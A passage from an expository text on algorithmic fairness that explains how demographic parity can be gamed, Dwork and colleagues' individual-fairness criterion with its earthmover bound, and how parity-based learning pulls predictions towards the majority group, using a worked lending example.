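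The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. In the lending example, the lender could accept everyone in group 1 who scores 0.8 and everyone in group 0 who scores 0.2. It would accept 40% of each group, and its records would later show repayment rates of 80% and 20%. Choosing the best 40% of group 0 would have raised that group's repayment rate to 60%. Carelessness can have a similar effect, as when a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but makes little effort to find the strongest.

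*A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (2016) makes the same point about algorithms, which can reach parity by changing the decisions for arbitrarily chosen members of the disadvantaged group. It still considers parity worth studying. A defender of parity can reply that a lender normally loses money by choosing badly, so a rule that maximises accuracy under parity will pick the strongest applicants from each group. That reply fails if the lender is prejudiced or if, as in the earlier example of biased labels, the data do not show who the strongest applicants are.

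The third case is subset targeting, which is possible because parity guarantees nothing for subgroups. Suppose 10% of HIV-positive people have AIDS. A classifier could put everyone with AIDS in one market segment, along with a random 10% of HIV-negative people. HIV-positive and HIV-negative people would then be equally likely to be in the segment, but a company that refused to serve it would turn away everyone with AIDS. Checking parity within subgroups would expose this if the auditor knew which subgroups to check and had enough data on them.

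Dwork and colleagues also describe what can go wrong without parity. Suppose a protected group makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A bank might reasonably show people with low scores a less generous offer. But a prejudiced bank could show them a hostile message instead, driving away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of its other customers. Parity would prevent this, because the bank would have to show the message to equal shares of both groups.

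### When treating similar people alike implies a small gap

Dwork and colleagues' own criterion requires a measure $d(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, of how different two people are for the task at hand. If $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for person $x$, a fair classifier must satisfy

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)\quad\text{for every pair of people.}$$

They ask how large the gap between two groups can be under this rule. If each member of one group is paired with a member of the other, the outcome distributions within a pair differ by at most $d(x,y)$, so the gap between the groups is at most the average of $d$ over the pairs. The best pairing gives the smallest such limit, called the earthmover or Wasserstein distance, here between groups of people instead of groups of scores. They use linear programming duality to prove that some classifier always reaches this limit when $d$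 is a proper distance. Treating similar people similarly therefore guarantees a TV gap of at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the earthmover distance between the groups is at most $\varepsilon$.

If $d$ is the difference between two applicants' scores in the lending example, the earthmover distance is 0.2. A lender reaches an acceptance gap of this size by accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score, which gives acceptance rates of 60% and 40%. The usual threshold of 0.6 violates Dwork and colleagues' criterion because it accepts applicants who score 0.6 and rejects those who score 0.4. The most accurate score-based rule that satisfies the criterion is right 60% of the time, so in this example the criterion reduces accuracy more than parity does for a lender that may use group membership.

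When the groups are far apart, treating similar people similarly no longer implies parity, and requiring both can leave only rules that treat nearly everyone the same. Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity but requiring similar treatment only within each group. Their method matches each member of the protected group with a mixture of people outside it, with the total distance kept as small as possible, and gives that member the mixture's chances of each outcome. Similar members of the protected group must get similar mixtures. This guards against the self-fulfilling prophecy, since a firm can no longer favour the group's weakest members while refusing its strongest.

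They also mention another justification for affirmative action, which is that the distance $d$ may be wrong. If one group has had worse schools, its strongest members may resemble the strongest members of the other group more than their test scores suggest. Changing $d$ to reflect this brings the groups closer, and treating similar people similarly then implies parity. This resembles the "we're all equal" worldview, but applies it to comparisons between people instead of to labels.

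### The pull towards the larger group

Parity requires the groups to have the same distribution of outcomes but does not specify which distribution. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) shows that when one group makes up more than half of the training data, standard methods can pull predictions towards that group's distribution. The main result concerns penalties on differences between groups in the share of each predicted label. For penalties on mutual information and maximal correlation, Lei, Gohari and Farnia find only weaker versions of the effect.

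The lending example shows why this happens. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, changing its decisions lowers overall accuracy far more than changing group 0's. The most accurate rule with parity therefore keeps group 1's acceptance rate at 70% and raises group 0's from 30% to 70%. Accuracy stays at 70% for group 1 but drops from 70% to 58% for group 0. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, to 68.8%, which hides the loss for the minority. If group 0 made up 90% instead, the best common rate would be 30%, and group 1's accuracy would fall to 58%.

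The minority may not regard this as a loss in the first case, where its members get more than twice as many loans, although many of the new borrowers will default. In the second case, a minority with a higher repayment rate loses more than half of its loans.

The effect can also discourage organisations from working together. Lei and colleagues tested federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Women made up 80% of one participant's training data and 20% of the others'. On the Adult data, a shared model trained with a parity penalty was significantly less accurate for the first participant than a fair model trained on that participant's data alone.

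The imbalance comes from counting every person's error equally when one group is much larger, not from parity itself. To correct it, Lei and colleagues train the model for the worst case over a range of group shares close to the observed one, which reduced the pull towards the majority in their experiments. If the lender in the example trained for the worst case over every possible mix of groups, it would accept half of each group and be right 66% of the time in both. With a 10% minority, this would lower overall accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the most accurate rule that has parity, but raise the minority's accuracy by 8 points.
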